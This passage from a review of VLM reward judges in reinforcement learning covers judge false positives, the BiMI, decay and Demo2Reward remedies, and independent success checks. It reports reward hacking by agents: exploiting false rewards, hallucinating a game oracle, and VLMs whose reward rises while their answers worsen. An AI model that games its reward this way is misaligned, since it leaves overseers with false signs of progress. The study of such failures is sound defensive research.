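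| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In MiniGrid and Crafter, the agent did worse with either VLM reward than with no added reward, and adding either one to DEIR cancelled much of DEIR's benefit. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge are too small to mean much. Crafter is also an unfair test of the judges, because a fixed list of instructions does not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this list held the agent back.

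Researchers tested the judges' errors by altering matching pairs of videos and instructions. They played videos backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two tasks or removed one of them. The judges still gave high scores to these mismatched pairs. Zheng and colleagues had found the same weakness with negation when they built a reward from word similarity. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

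The judges' accuracy on test data was a poor guide to how often they would err during training. In Crafter, about 98% of the test examples that the judges accepted were correct, but those examples came from expert play, while a learning agent produces many situations that no expert would.

Huang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by writing simulated judges with access to the game's internal state. The agent had to leave a room in Montezuma's Revenge through a particular door. The table gives the share of agents that reached the exit and the area under the reward curve, which is larger when an agent learns sooner.

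| Rewards added to PPO | Area under curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Correct rewards for each instruction | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND and correct rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

An agent with RND alone receives no reward for following instructions, so Huang and colleagues treat it as the case in which a judge misses every success. This agent did much better than those whose judges produced false positives. The judge that ignored order caused the most harm. Agents kept collecting the reward for walking to the door, although they needed a key to open it. As in the example of the two corridors, the false reward was easier to reach than the real one.

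The agent given only correct rewards learned more slowly than the agent given only RND. The RND agent found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while the other agent followed the walkthrough down a ladder and along a conveyor belt. Even a judge that makes no errors can therefore slow learning if the instructions describe a worse route.

In another simulation, Huang and colleagues either removed a given percentage of the correct rewards or added a one-time reward of 0.1 to the same percentage of places on the map. The added rewards did more damage, but a map has far more places than correct rewards, so the same percentage meant far more added rewards than removed ones. Huang and colleagues also concede that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore.

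### Thresholds and limits on repetition

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, removes low-confidence rewards by requiring the similarity score to exceed a threshold set from correct examples. It rewards each instruction at most once, and reduces that reward by the share of steps on which the judge accepted the instruction in the previous round of play. If the judge accepted "climbing the ladder" on 30% of those steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.7.

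In MiniGrid, the threshold and the one-time rule raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and the subtraction raised it to 37.5. Adding DEIR brought the score to 57.7, barely above the 55.5 for DEIR alone. The combination helped more in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.267, compared with 0.174 for DEIR alone. In Crafter, the combination scored only 11.0, below the agent with no added reward. The subtraction by itself lowered the score in Crafter because the player has to drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduces the reward for frequent events.

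No threshold removes an error that the judge makes with high confidence, such as accepting two tasks in the wrong order. Motif's threshold would not have prevented the oracle hack either, because the agent learned the hack from rewards for events that deserved high scores.

An episodic count reduces the reward for repetition. If the dead end's reward of 0.05 is divided by the cube of the count, it adds up to about 0.06 over 100 steps instead of 5, and the left corridor is again the better choice. Motif's count kept the agent from returning endlessly to armour and weapons it could not use in the same way. But the count can only limit a false reward if the program detects the repeat, which is harder with images than with game messages. It also has no effect on an exploit that needs to work only once per episode, like the hallucinated oracle.

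### Decay

Gradually reducing the judge's reward to zero during training eventually removes its false positives, along with its correct rewards. Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2021. It reduces the added reward while raising the discount factor, so that the agent relies less on the judge and more on distant task rewards. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the method helps when a vision-language model (VLM) judge is faulty.

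As with any bonus, the agent has to find the task reward before the decay ends, and an agent that has spent its training in the dead end may not. Assemble-Nut had no separate task reward to find. In the oracle task, decay would have removed Motif's reward but left the faulty task reward, so an agent that had already learned to hallucinate the oracle would still have been rewarded for doing it.

### Demonstrations

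Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to improve the judge's instruction before training begins. A person labels each frame of a demonstration according to whether the task is complete. The program then cuts the demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different frames, so three demonstrations provide many examples of unfinished attempts. A second VLM sees the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and writes a new version. The program keeps the new version if it increases

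share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01·share of finished clips accepted

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising success. An instruction that rejects every clip scores 1, the same as one that accepts every success and 1% of the unfinished clips. The search can get stuck on instructions that reject everything, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times per task, with 100 rewrites per run, and kept the best result.

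The table gives the share of clips that the judge accepted, before and after this process.

| Task | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after | Finished, before | Finished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The process removed every false positive on these clips, but in the last two tasks the judge recognised fewer successes than before. Some of the new instructions work better even though they describe the scene incorrectly. The one for Stick-Pull describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper makes it look different to the model.

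Gumbsch and colleagues tested whether better judgements improved robots' performance, using the judge to give a single reward at the end of each episode. On four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% and outperformed all the other VLM rewards, most of which led to almost no success. Agents trained on the true reward still did better on some tasks. A real robot putting a lid on a pot did about as well with Demo2Reward as with a hand-written test of success, averaged over three runs.

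These agents also learned directly from the demonstrations, so they did not have to discover the task themselves. That may be why a judge that misses most successes was still useful. The zero false-positive rate applies only to clips from demonstrations, which contain few of the strange positions that a learning agent tries. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the view changes.

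### Checks of true success

The failure in Assemble-Nut was easy to see because the simulator measured success separately from the judge. Without that measurement, the rising reward would have looked like progress. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap between reward and performance when they trained VLMs to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. They used a much larger VLM to evaluate the results. When the reward strongly favoured refusal, the smallest model's reward rose while its answers got worse, and the evaluator classified 42.6% of them as reward hacking.

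Comparing answers with reference keywords reduced this share to 25.5%, but adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, because the model could mention objects without using the image properly. In a separate chart task, a VLM that checked the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking. Yao and colleagues conclude that an extra check helps only if it is reliable. Their own evaluator is also a model and can make mistakes.

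The measure of an agent's success has to be independent of the reward it is trained on. In the oracle task, the success rate came from the same faulty test as the reward, so it counted every hallucination as a success. Klissarov and colleagues discovered the problem only by looking at how the agent played.
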